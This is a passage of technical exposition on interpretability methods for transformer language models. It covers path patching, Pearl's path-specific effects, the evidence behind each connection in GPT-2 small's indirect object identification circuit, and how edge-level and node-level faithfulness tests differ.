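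But a researcher who wants to know whether one head uses another's output has no reason to separate those paths. Single paths are the right unit for a claim about a whole route from prompt to answer, but there are too many to test. Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the logits and extend only the partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. On a public benchmark that scores circuits for the indirect object task, their contrast-prompt version scored 2.24 on GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for the best method. On the larger Qwen-2.5 it scored only 0.35, compared with 0.28 for a random circuit and 1.63 for the best method. They suspect that the search found too few edges in the deeper model, which would be a problem with the search and not with the intervention.

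### Path-specific effects and the limits of identifying them

The idea of an effect along chosen paths comes from research on causal inference in medicine and social science. Judea Pearl defined it in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001 (Pearl, 2013). In one of his examples, a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may also affect their recovery. The drug's "natural direct effect" is the change in recovery if patients took the drug but each took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes from a reference value to a new one, but the change spreads only along a chosen set of edges. Every other edge carries the value it would have had if the cause had not changed.

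Pearl illustrates this with a cause X that affects Z and W, where Z also affects W, and Z and W both affect the outcome Y. He wants the effect along X → Z → W → Y. His graph matches the two-layer network, with f0 as Z and f1 as W, except that it has no direct link from X to Y. Applying his recipe to the network, with the clean input as the reference value, gives the 6 in the third row of the table. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe their construction as a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

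Outside neural networks, researchers often can't measure such an effect. No patient can be both treated and untreated, so nobody can observe how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without the drug. Under certain independence assumptions, researchers can still estimate the average natural direct effect by combining results from different groups. Pearl noted that these assumptions weren't enough for his example with Z and W, and left open which path-specific effects could be estimated.

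Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) showed in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that a path-specific effect cannot be estimated, even with data from every possible experiment, if an open route leads from the cause to some variable W and both an open route and a blocked route lead from W to the outcome. All other path-specific effects can be estimated if the variables have no hidden common causes. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. This effect cannot be estimated because the pneumonia would have to develop as it does with AZT for its direct effect on survival, but as it does without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use.

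Statisticians call a variable in this position a recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains the restriction as a rule that each edge leaving the treatment can have only one treatment value. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes such variables as a frequent reason standard analyses of indirect effects fail in complex systems.

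In the two-layer network, f0 is a recanting witness whenever its two readers get different versions of its output. The experiment still works because the researcher can run the same network on both prompts, which no one can do with a patient, and the first run does not affect the second. The researcher also has the function that each component computes and can evaluate it on any combination of inputs, including those that never occur together. The researcher can inspect every intermediate value too, so no hidden common cause can distort the comparison. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen note that assumptions about how one unit would respond under two conflicting treatments are generally impossible to test. But they allow that someone might construct the joint responses explicitly for units such as logic gates in a digital circuit, and a trained network is a system of that type.

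With full access, researchers can therefore compute an exact answer for one pair of prompts. They still have to sample prompts to learn whether the answer holds more widely, and they have to decide whether the computed quantity is evidence of how the mechanism is organized.

### Edge interventions as node interventions on a larger graph

One reason to doubt that edge interventions are a new kind of test is that they can look like node interventions in a larger network. Suppose we insert two relay nodes, r₁ between f0 and f1, and r₂ between f0 and the output, and let each copy f0's value. The enlarged network computes the same function. Replacing f0's value with 0 for f1 alone now amounts to setting r₁ to 0, which is a node intervention. Likewise, every path intervention is a choice of values for input nodes in the path-copied network. Perhaps, then, mutual manipulability already covers organization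 once we apply it to enough nodes.

Specialists in causal inference have disagreed about a similar question, whether to represent a blocked path as an extra variable in a more refined model. Pearl considered this unnatural, and his definition avoids the need for it. He also suggested that changing which signals drive a mechanism is more fundamental to causation than fixing the mechanism's output. Robins and Richardson (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, favor the larger graph. They split a treatment into separable components and define direct effects through ordinary interventions on those components, so that a future randomized trial could test claims about those effects. In Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's example of such a split, if smoking affected cardiovascular disease only through nicotine, nicotine-free cigarettes would remove smoking's effect on that disease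 and leave its other effects in place.

Whether a given medical treatment can be split like this is an open empirical question, but the split is always possible in a network because copying a number changes nothing. The objection is therefore right about the operation, and a researcher may describe it whichever way is convenient.

The relay r₁ does no work of its own and only represents what f0 sends to f1, so the finding that r₁ matters is a finding about how f0 and f1 are connected. A researcher listing working parts would have no reason to include r₁, so it doesn't follow that the test for components already covered organization. In the earlier two-part systems, A and B passed as components both in the chain and in parallel, but a relay from A to B would matter only in the chain.

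The top-down half of the mutual manipulability test, which changes the task and records the relays, can't show which of the two connections the network depends on. In any ordinary run, r₁ and r₂ carry the same value because both copy f0, so changing the task changes them equally. Only the bottom-up half of the test can distinguish between edges.

### Conflicting copies of one output

A more serious objection is that the intervention creates a state that no input to the network produces. In an ordinary run, f1 and the output always receive the same value from f0. When a researcher replaces that value for f1 alone, f1 receives 0 while the output receives 2. Craver and colleagues require an artificially driven neuron to stay within its natural range of activity, and an edge intervention might seem to violate that requirement by design.

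Node interventions already cause part of this problem. Replacing f0 for every component that reads it combines an f0 of 0 with an x of 1, and no input produces that combination either. An edge intervention also gives different components different values of f0. This difference can't affect f1 itself, since f1's output depends only on what f1 receives, but it can affect a later component that reads from both f0 and f1, as f2 does in the three-layer version. Mixed states of this kind occur in a transformer only when an experimenter creates them, but they sometimes arise in social life. Pearl's example is an employer who may not ask about applicants' sex, although sex has influenced their qualifications.

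An extreme case shows the harm this could do. Suppose f1 received x and f0(x) separately and output 0 when f0(x) equals 2x and −10 otherwise. On every ordinary input, f1 would contribute nothing. Patching the edge from f0 to f1 would still lower the output by 10, making the connection look important. What f1 computes does depend on f0, but this dependence has no role in the network's normal behaviour. Ordinary node patching of f0 would give the same misleading result.

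The choice of contrast input reduces this risk. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which it usually continues with another number. They fed activations from a noisy version of the prompt to two heads, one at a time, and the probability of a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5% for one head and 83.9% for the other. When the activations came from a prompt with a different number in place of N, the probability stayed at 88.0% and 88.3%. They suspect that both heads help to recognize that a number came before the hyphen, which is still true in the prompt with a different number. They add that no one can be certain which result better represents the true mechanism without knowing what that mechanism is. These experiments were on whole heads, but the same reasoning applies to what a head sends along one edge.

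Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also recommend using the same contrast input for all the unimportant paths. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later one averages their outputs. With one contrast prompt, the average is a value that the network would produce on that prompt. With three different prompts, it may be a value that no prompt produces, and later layers may respond to it in unusual ways. As a further safeguard, the researcher can compare the query, key or value recorded in the third of the four forward passes with those the receiver takes on a range of ordinary prompts. Craver and colleagues set a similar requirement for stimulated neurons.

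If f1 did not depend on f0, replacing the signal f1 receives from f0 would have no effect, whatever the contrast input. A positive result therefore establishes that the receiver's computation depends on the sender's signal and that this dependence can change the output. Whether the result also shows that the network relies on this dependence in ordinary use depends on how closely the replacement resembles the signals the receiver normally gets.

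### How the graph decides what an edge is

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish three equivalent ways to draw a transformer. The residual view keeps the shared stream, the factorized view links every component directly to all earlier ones, and the "treeified" view separates every path. In the residual view of the two-layer network, a single edge carries all of A to f1, and replacing it with its contrast value lowers the output by 9. In the factorized view, that edge splits into one from f0 and one from x. Replacing the edge from f0 lowers the output by 6, and replacing the edge from x lowers it by 3.

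The treatment of MLP layers makes a similar difference. Suppose f0 is an attention head and f1 is an MLP layer. If f1 is a node, patching the direct connection from f0 to the output lowers the score by 2. If f1 is part of the connection, as in the procedure of Wang and colleagues, the connection includes the route through f1, and patching it lowers the score by 8. Both figures are correct, but readers can't tell what either one measures unless the researcher describes the graph. A graph whose only nodes are heads also hides any work the MLP layers do between heads, because that work becomes part of the edges. In the task Wang and colleagues studied, GPT-2 small still did well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first.

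Layer normalization complicates even a direct connection. Before a head reads the stream, the model rescales the whole vector to a standard length. Suppose the sender's term has length 4, everything else in the stream adds up to a vector of length 3, and the two are at right angles, so the total length is 5. If a researcher replaces the sender's term with zero, the total length drops to 3, and normalization makes everything else 5/3 times as large as before. The receiver then gets stronger signals from all the other senders, although none of them has changed. Wang and colleagues recompute the normalization, which counts this rescaling as part of the sender's effect. Keeping the scale from the clean run excludes it. The difference is small if the replacement has about the same length as the original, which is another reason to prefer a closely matched contrast prompt to zero ablation.

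Researchers can also divide the nodes further. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list several rewrites that leave the network's outputs unchanged, such as splitting an attention layer into heads, a prompt into separate tokens, or an activation into its average value and the remainder. Each rewrite creates edges that the coarser graph didn't have. Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in choices such as the size of the nodes and whether to intervene on nodes, edges or paths.

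Whether path patching finds a connection can depend on how the graph is drawn. Take a network with output f0(x) + x, where f0(x) = −x, so the output is always 0. In a graph with separate edges for f0 and for x, replacing an input of 1 with 0 along either edge alone changes the output by 1, so both connections appear to matter. Replacing it along both edges changes nothing. If the graph instead represents f0(x) + x as a single node, that node is 0 on every input, and no experiment on it will show that x affects the output.

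## The connections of the indirect object identification circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a diagram of attention heads joined by arrows to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Path patching directly supports some of the arrows. Others are inferred from where a head attends, or from a reasonable guess about what input it requires from earlier components.

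### The task and the claimed circuit

The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). The subject, "John", appears twice, and Wang and colleagues call the two occurrences S1 and S2. The other two important positions are S1+1, the token after the first "John" (here "went"), and END, the last token of the prompt ("to"), where the model produces its answer. The prompts follow 15 sentence templates, with the two names in either order at the start. Wang and colleagues filled them with 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects, all one token long so that positions line up across prompts.

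Over 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But it gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%, so much of the remaining probability went to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task. The lower figure may only reflect stricter scoring, since a model can score "Mary" above "John" and still rank another word above both.

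A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. A head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Claimed role |
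|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 → S1 | Mark "went" as the word that follows "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 → S1 | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 → S1+1 | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END → S2 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END → IO | Copy "Mary" to the output |
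| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END → IO | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END → names, with varied preferences | Take over when the Name Movers are ablated |

In the abstract of their 2023 ICLR version, Wang and colleagues count 28 heads, still in seven classes. Later work also differs slightly on which heads belong to the circuit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which uses the circuit as a test case, counts ten of its heads in layer 8 or earlier, where the table has 13. Leaving out 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which Wang and colleagues call "fuzzy" because their attention is spread over several tokens, would account for the difference.

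The contrast prompts keep the sentence template but use three unrelated names, which removes both the identity of the original names and the repetition of one of them. Patching a connection that carries only what the two prompts share, such as the fact that a name appears at a certain position, therefore has no effect, however much the model depends on that connection.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They first patched each head's direct connection to the logits, then took the heads with the largest effects as the next receivers and looked for heads that affected those. At each step they plotted the change in logit difference for every sender and selected the heads that stood out. They gave no numerical cut-off, so where they report "no significant effect", there may still be a small one.

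### From the last heads to the logits

The first receiver was the final state of the residual stream at END. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, so these heads push the answer towards "Mary". Patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large increase, so these heads push it away from "Mary". All five are in the last three layers, and hardly any other head had a sizeable direct effect.

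Path patching holds the other heads at their clean outputs, so the drop for head 9.9 must come from what that head itself adds to the residual stream, not from a head in layer 10 or 11 that relays its signal.

Patching doesn't show what the heads write, so Wang and colleagues ran further tests. On clean prompts, the positive heads attend to the IO token with an average probability of 0.59. The more a head attends to a name, the more its output raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that position. The name was among the five tokens whose logits rose most in over 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. Based on these results,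 the researchers called the three heads Name Movers.

The two Negative Name Movers behave the same way with the sign reversed. When Wang and colleagues negated the heads' matrices, the name ranked in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They guessed that such heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit its loss when it is confidently wrong. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* calls one of them, head 10.7, a copy-suppression head, following later work by McDougall and colleagues. This changes the description of what the head does, but not its connection to the logits or the sign of its effect.

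This step may not carry over neatly to bigger models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads affect the logits directly, but not all of these heads attend to the two names.

### From the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers

On a clean prompt, the Name Movers attend much more to "Mary" than to "John", and something earlier in the model must cause this. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the queries, which the Name Movers compute at END. They set aside the values because the copying test suggested that these heads simply copy the token they attend to, and the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before any name has repeated, so its key probably contains little about the task.

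Wang and colleagues patched each earlier head's connections to the queries of all three Name Movers at once. For four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, this caused a significant drop in the logit difference. When they patched the connections from all four together, the Name Movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". They show the size of the shift only in a bar chart, but its direction is clear and is why they named the four heads S-Inhibition Heads.

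The attention measurement is the counterpart of setting A and reading B in the two-part systems. The S-Inhibition Heads were not among the heads with a large direct effect on the logits, and they did have a clear effect by way of the Name Movers' queries. On the clean prompts, then, the two groups work mainly as a chain and not in parallel. (Once the Name Movers are gone, the S-Inhibition Heads do show some direct positive effect.)

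Connections only run forward, which already fixes the order of the chain. Path patching shows that influence actually flows along the chain and contributes to the answer. It also shows that the S-Inhibition Heads act on the Name Movers through their queries, affecting where they attend but not what they copy from there. This happens at END, where the S-Inhibition Heads write and the Name Movers read. The S-Inhibition Heads attend from END to the second "John" with an average probability of 0.51, so they move information from that position to END, where the Name Movers form their queries.

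Four senders and three receivers make 12 possible connections between single heads, but the experiments did not test these separately. Each experiment changed one sender's signal to all three receivers, so a drop shows that the sender affects at least one of them. The arrow in the diagram joins two classes of heads, and some of the 12 connections it represents may have no effect.

### From the repeated name to the S-Inhibition Heads

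Wang and colleagues patched all three types of input to the S-Inhibition Heads, and patching the values gave the strongest results. The logit difference fell when they used contrast outputs to patch the connections to these values from four heads that write at the S2 position. These four heads form two pairs with different attention patterns.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" back to the first. Wang and colleagues classed them as Duplicate Token Heads and tested this classification outside the task, on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Both were among the three heads in the model that attended most strongly from a token to its earlier occurrence.

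Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". This is the pattern of induction heads, already known from other work, which attend to whatever followed a recurring token last time and raise the score of that word as the next one. Both heads did this strongly on the repeated random sequences. In the name task, where predicting "went" again would be useless, their output instead serves as input to the S-Inhibition Heads' values. Their role here differs from the one researchers first described for induction heads because a different later component uses their output. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the S-Inhibition Heads use it.

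Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, were included in the circuit because they contribute positively through the S-Inhibition Heads' keys at S2. Wang and colleagues suspect that these heads amplify the signal from the other Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, but did not test this. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also seem to act through the keys, but with the opposite sign to their effect through the values, so each would help the answer through one input of the receiver and hurt it through the other. Ablating head 3.0 as a node would show only its net effect.

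No head had a significant effect through the S-Inhibition Heads' queries, but this test could miss some effects. The queries come from the token "to", which is the same in both prompts. If an earlier head makes the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the subject of the last clause on every prompt of this type, patching from the contrast prompt would leave that signal almost unchanged. The null result is still evidence against any single head sending the queries a strong signal that depends on the repeated name. Wang and colleagues list the attention of the S-Inhibition Heads among the things they don't understand.

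If the model uses repetition to rule out "John", then repeating "Mary" should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. Inserting a sentence about John instead left the logit difference at 3.64 and the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop. This supports the general idea behind the circuit but not any particular connection in it, since any mechanism that rules out repeated names would fail in the same way. The S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary" on these prompts, which could not be observed on the original prompts.

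### From the Previous Token Heads to the Induction Heads

At the second "John", an induction head attends to "went", the token after the first "John", even though the two words don't resemble each other. In the standard account, this is possible because of an earlier head. At "went", that head attends to the previous token and writes a record that it was "John". The induction head's query at the second "John" then matches the key at "went", which includes that record.

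This account predicts a connection to the keys of the Induction Heads at S1+1. Wang and colleagues patched each earlier head's connection to those keys and found that the logit difference fell mainly for heads 4.11 and 2.2. These two heads attend to the preceding token on random sequences more strongly than any other heads in the model. The patching result and the attention pattern come from different prompts and different measurements, so their agreement is good evidence for the mechanism.

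Researchers had also described a variant in GPT-2 in which an earlier head contributes to the induction head's query. Wang and colleagues therefore patched the queries of the Induction Heads at S2 as well, and found no significant effect. This null result is more informative than the one for the S-Inhibition Heads, because the name at S2 differs between the clean and contrast prompts, so any head that passed it on would send a different signal. But the experiment tested only attention heads as senders, so the query may still come straight from the token vector for "John", perhaps through the first MLP layer.

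With this step, the patched connections form a complete route across the sentence. Information about the first "John" moves to "went", then to the second "John", and then to END, where it changes the Name Movers' queries and therefore the logits.

### Tested and untested arrows

The published diagram doesn't show which arrows came from an intervention. The table sorts the connections by the evidence Wang and colleagues gave for them in 2022.

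| Sender | Receiver, input and position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers, Negative Name Movers | Logits, at END | Path patching; large effects, positive and negative |
| Each MLP layer | Logits, at END | Path patching, one layer at a time; no role assigned |
| S-Inhibition Heads | Name Movers' queries, at END | Path patching; clear effect, and attention shifts |
| Any component | Name Movers' values, at the names | No patching; inferred from the copying test |
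| Any component | Name Movers' keys, at the names | No patching; assumed to matter little |
| Any component | Inputs of the Negative and Backup Name Movers | No patching |
| 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | S-Inhibition Heads' values, at S2 | Path patching; clear effect |
| 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | S-Inhibition Heads' keys, at S2 | Path patching; positive effect, role a guess |
| Any earlier head | S-Inhibition Heads' queries, at END | Path patching; no significant effect |
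| 2.2, 4.11 | Induction Heads' keys, at S1+1 | Path patching; clear effect |
| Any earlier head | Induction Heads' queries, at S2 | Path patching; no significant effect |
| Any component | Induction Heads' values, at S1+1 | No patching |
| Any component | All inputs of the Duplicate Token Heads | No patching; role inferred from attention patterns |
| Any component | All inputs of the Previous Token Heads | No patching; role inferred from attention patterns |
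| MLP layers | Inputs of any head | No separate test; MLP layers count as part of the connections |

The gaps at the Name Movers are easy to overlook because those heads are so well studied. The copying test shows that a Name Mover can reproduce the name from the stream after the first MLP layer. It does not show that the name reaches the head in that form on a real prompt, where eight or more further layers have changed the stream. The argument about the keys concerns "Mary" at its first mention and applies less easily to the second "John", whose key could encode that the name is repeated and so reduce the Name Movers' attention even without the S-Inhibition Heads. Wang and colleagues could have checked this with path patching but chose to follow the queries, which seemed more likely to matter.

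Path patching established that the S-Inhibition Heads use the outputs of the Duplicate Token Heads. Wang and colleagues only conjecture, from the behaviour of the Duplicate Token Heads, what makes these heads attend to the earlier occurrence of a token. They say they ran out of time for the obvious checks, such as testing whether the query and key matrices detect a match between two identical token vectors, or whether the value and output matrices copy information about position. They also left out the parameter-level analysis of the Induction Heads that earlier work had used.

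The MLP layers are the largest omission. The model can't do the task without them. Removing all but the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues patched each MLP layer's direct connection to the logits, but they never used an MLP layer as a receiver or as a sender to a head. An arrow from head 3.0 to the S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 may therefore represent a signal that several MLP layers have changed along the way.

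### Later tests of the same connections

The most useful follow-up on particular arrows comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*. They asked how two heads in different layers communicate through the residual stream, and took one known connection of each input type from this circuit. They started with the weights. An existing measure, the composition score, compares the matrix W₁ with which the earlier head writes and the matrix W₂ with which the later head reads:

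CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. A high score means that the later head responds strongly to the kinds of vector the earlier head produces. The score was mostly noise when applied to whole heads. Pairs of heads that path patching had connected did not reliably score higher than random pairs, which confirms that the weights alone are a poor guide to which connections matter.

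Merullo and colleagues then split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which can write in only one direction of the residual stream. One part of 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's connection to the queries of Name Mover 9.9, and a single part also dominated in each of the other S-Inhibition Heads. To test whether these parts matter, the researchers deleted them from the weights one at a time and measured how much more 9.9 attends to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting a head's best-scoring part generally reduced this preference by 7 to 14%, but deleting 7.3's part alone had little effect. Removing 7.3 also made the least difference of any S-Inhibition Head in the 2022 study, so its connection to the Name Movers is probably the weakest of the four.

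Deleting part of a head's matrix is a node intervention, so a head in layer 8 could relay a change in 7.9 to 9.9. But Merullo and colleagues chose that part based on how 9.9 reads the residual stream, and they measured 9.9's attention, so the result supports the connection by a method quite different from path patching. The selected directions also affect the model's output. When only these directions were patched between closely matched prompts, the logit difference fell by 97.5%, and the model switched to the other prompt's answer 35% of the time.

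Their evidence for the value connection is less direct. Two parts of Duplicate Token Head 3.0 had high scores with the S-Inhibition Heads. Adding a signal along those two directions, just before the S-Inhibition Heads, changed which name head 9.9 avoided. But they added the signal at the position of "Mary" or the first "John", whereas the connection in the 2022 circuit is at the second "John". Every later component could also read the added signal. The experiment shows that the model can respond to such a signal, but it does not repeat the original test.

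For the key connection, from a Previous Token Head to an Induction Head, they found no comparable channel in one or two directions. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because the signal could be spread over many directions. But it is the only one of the three connections that evidence from the weights does not yet support.

Other recent work confirms the heads in the circuit more than the connections between them. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applied ordinary activation patching to GPT-2 small and again found large positive effects for 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and a strong negative one for 10.7 (which it calls a backup head, although Wang and colleagues classed it as a Negative Name Mover). It presents this as recovering the circuit, but patching whole heads doesn't test the connections. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a case study built on the same task,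 restates the head classes and the S-Inhibition Heads' effect on the Name Movers' queries as established.

Two automated searches come closer to a retest. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, repeated the backward search with path patching, using fixed statistical thresholds instead of judgement. They found a circuit of 21 heads that kept 96.95% of the logit difference. They too left out the MLP layers, and they report which heads the search selected but not which connections. Brunello and colleagues, who follow single paths from input to logits, say that their method also recovers the known circuit. Because a path includes its edges, such agreement is evidence about the connections as well as the heads.

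## Testing a complete set of connections

Each path patching experiment on the indirect object circuit tested one connection or a small group of them. Researchers who publish a whole circuit usually also claim that its connections are enough to produce the behaviour without the model's other connections. Experiments on single edges can't establish this, because a thousand omitted edges could each have an effect too small to stand out and still produce much of the behaviour together.

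The test of this larger claim works like the one for a list of paths. On the clean input, the researcher replaces the signal on every edge outside the circuit, while each edge inside it carries whatever its sender computes from the inputs it now receives. Faithfulness is a measure of how close the logits stay to those of the untouched model. When logit difference is the measure of behaviour, researchers often report it as a percentage:

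faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference) × 100

### Keeping edges and keeping nodes

An easier test keeps components instead of connections. The researcher replaces the output of every node outside the circuit and lets the nodes inside it send their outputs to every node that reads them. This preserves all the connections among the circuit's nodes, including any that the circuit diagram omits.

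The two-layer network from the discussion of path patching shows the difference between the node-level and edge-level tests. In that network, f0 doubles its input, f1 triples its input, and a clean input of 1 gives an output of 12. Suppose a diagram includes only the chain from x to f0 to f1 to the output. Both layers are in the diagram, so the node-level test replaces nothing and the chain scores 100%. In the edge-level test, with a contrast input of 0, f1 receives 2 from f0 and nothing from x. It outputs 6, and nothing else reaches the output, so the chain scores 50%. A diagram with the layers in parallel, each reading x and writing to the output but not connected to each other, also scores 100% in the node-level test, but only 42% in the edge-level test.

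A node-level test can show that a list of components is incomplete, but not that the connections drawn between them are wrong. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit form 295 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Each receiving head has three inputs, so there are 885 possible connections. Specifying the token position where each head acts rules out some of these, but the node-level test leaves all the others intact, so any diagram of the same heads at the same positions would get the same score.

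In trained models the gap can be large. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia language models copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They searched for circuits on common and rare tokens and took the edges that recurred in all five test conditions. Accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 across the models when they kept every outgoing connection of the nodes where those edges start, but from 0.12 to 0.62 when they kept only the edges themselves. In the largest model, accuracy fell from about 0.97 with all of those outgoing connections to 0.12 with only the recurring edges.

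The list of nodes is also less informative than the list of edges about how one task differs from another. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that circuits for different tasks in Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, overlap much more in their nodes than in their edges. Some of this difference is expected, because circuits that share an edge must also share the nodes it connects, but can share nodes without sharing any edges. Still, the result fits the idea that a model uses many of the same parts for different tasks and connects them differently.

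### The original validation of the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their complete circuit by intervening on nodes. They took every head outside the circuit, and the circuit's own heads at positions where they had no claimed role, and replaced each output with its average over prompts that contain three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each sentence template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. Averages over the original prompts would have overstated the circuit's performance, because a name repeats in all of those prompts and the averages would have kept that information. The replacements lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's value.

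Wang and colleagues also tested minimality, meaning that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, they looked for a set of other circuit heads such that, once that set was removed, removing the head too would change the logit difference. For most heads, they used the other heads in its class, because heads that do the same job can hide the effect of removing any one of them. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. This is a low threshold, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little. The test also removes whole heads, so it gives no evidence that any particular connection is necessary.

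A smaller version of the circuit was more faithful than the full one. It had 13 heads, leaving out the Negative and Backup Name Movers and the three "fuzzy" heads, and came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, compared with 0.46 for all 26 heads. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because it did better on some of their completeness tests.

Researchers disagree about whether Wang and colleagues' original study of the indirect object circuit made a claim about edges. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) treats manually found circuits as lists of important components and compares only nodes with them. Miller and colleagues treat the circuit as a set of edges that was tested at the level of nodes. Miller and colleagues' reading seems fairer, since path patching had supported many of the edges individually, but Wang and colleagues had not tested them as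 a set.

### The edge-level retest

Miller and colleagues ran that test by keeping the claimed edges at the claimed token positions and replacing everything else with averages. The median score across prompts was well above 100%. They call this concerning because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis.

Faithfulness measures agreement with the model, not performance on the task, so a score above 100% is also a mismatch. Suppose some connections add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 1.44, giving 3.56. A diagram with only the helpful connections would score 140%, which is as far from the model as 60%, and would leave out a real part of the mechanism. The excess may come from the Negative Name Movers. Wang and colleagues never patched the connections into these heads, so a diagram could easily leave out the signals that direct their attention. The heads would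 then subtract less from the logit difference.

Some researchers now reject a circuit if it scores too far above 100%. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic, accepts a circuit only if it scores between 99% and 101%. This rule excludes the diagram that scored 140%, but a circuit can still score within the range because the helpful and harmful connections it omits happen to cancel out.

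Miller and colleagues also varied the details of the test without changing the circuit. Their main results for the indirect object circuit were as follows.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Keep the claimed edges instead of the claimed nodes | Substantially higher |
| Replace with activations from single contrast prompts instead of averages | Lower, but statistically significant only in the node-level test |
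| Ablate at every token position instead of distinguishing the claimed ones | Lower |
| Use prompts that name the subject first instead of second | Higher |
| Average over more contrast prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of taking a percentage of the averages | Substantially higher |

The 87% figure therefore comes from one combination of choices. Miller and colleagues think some of these choices have a right answer. In their view, researchers should ablate edges if the circuit consists of edges, and if it specifies token positions, they should take those positions into account when testing it.

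Positions also mattered in a second circuit, which Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had found in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. They had specified edges and positions but tested whole heads at all positions. When Miller and colleagues limited the test to the specified positions, the circuit scored low. They infer that the heads contribute significantly at positions that the diagram leaves out. Edge-level scores for this circuit were also much better when the replacement values were averages than when they were activations from a contrast prompt.

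### How the replacement value defines the task

To see why the replacement value matters so much, Miller and colleagues used a small transformer whose mechanism they knew because a tool called Tracr had compiled it from a short program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the string "y x z x w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

An attention head in the second layer receives a direct connection from the input but uses only the positional information it carries. The third character is third in every string, so this information is the same for the clean and contrast inputs. The edge can therefore be left out of the circuit when its signal is replaced with the contrast value, but it has to stay in when the signal is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the positional information. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had treated the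 zero-ablation circuit as the true one, so three search methods that relied on contrast values appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the contrast-value circuit instead, all three matched it exactly.

Both tests are correct about the wiring, and the head does need information about the position. They differ in the phenomenon that the circuit is supposed to explain, because the replacement value helps define that phenomenon. Miller and colleagues make the same point about the indirect object task. They recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to those who want only the mechanism that selects the right name once the model is going to output one.

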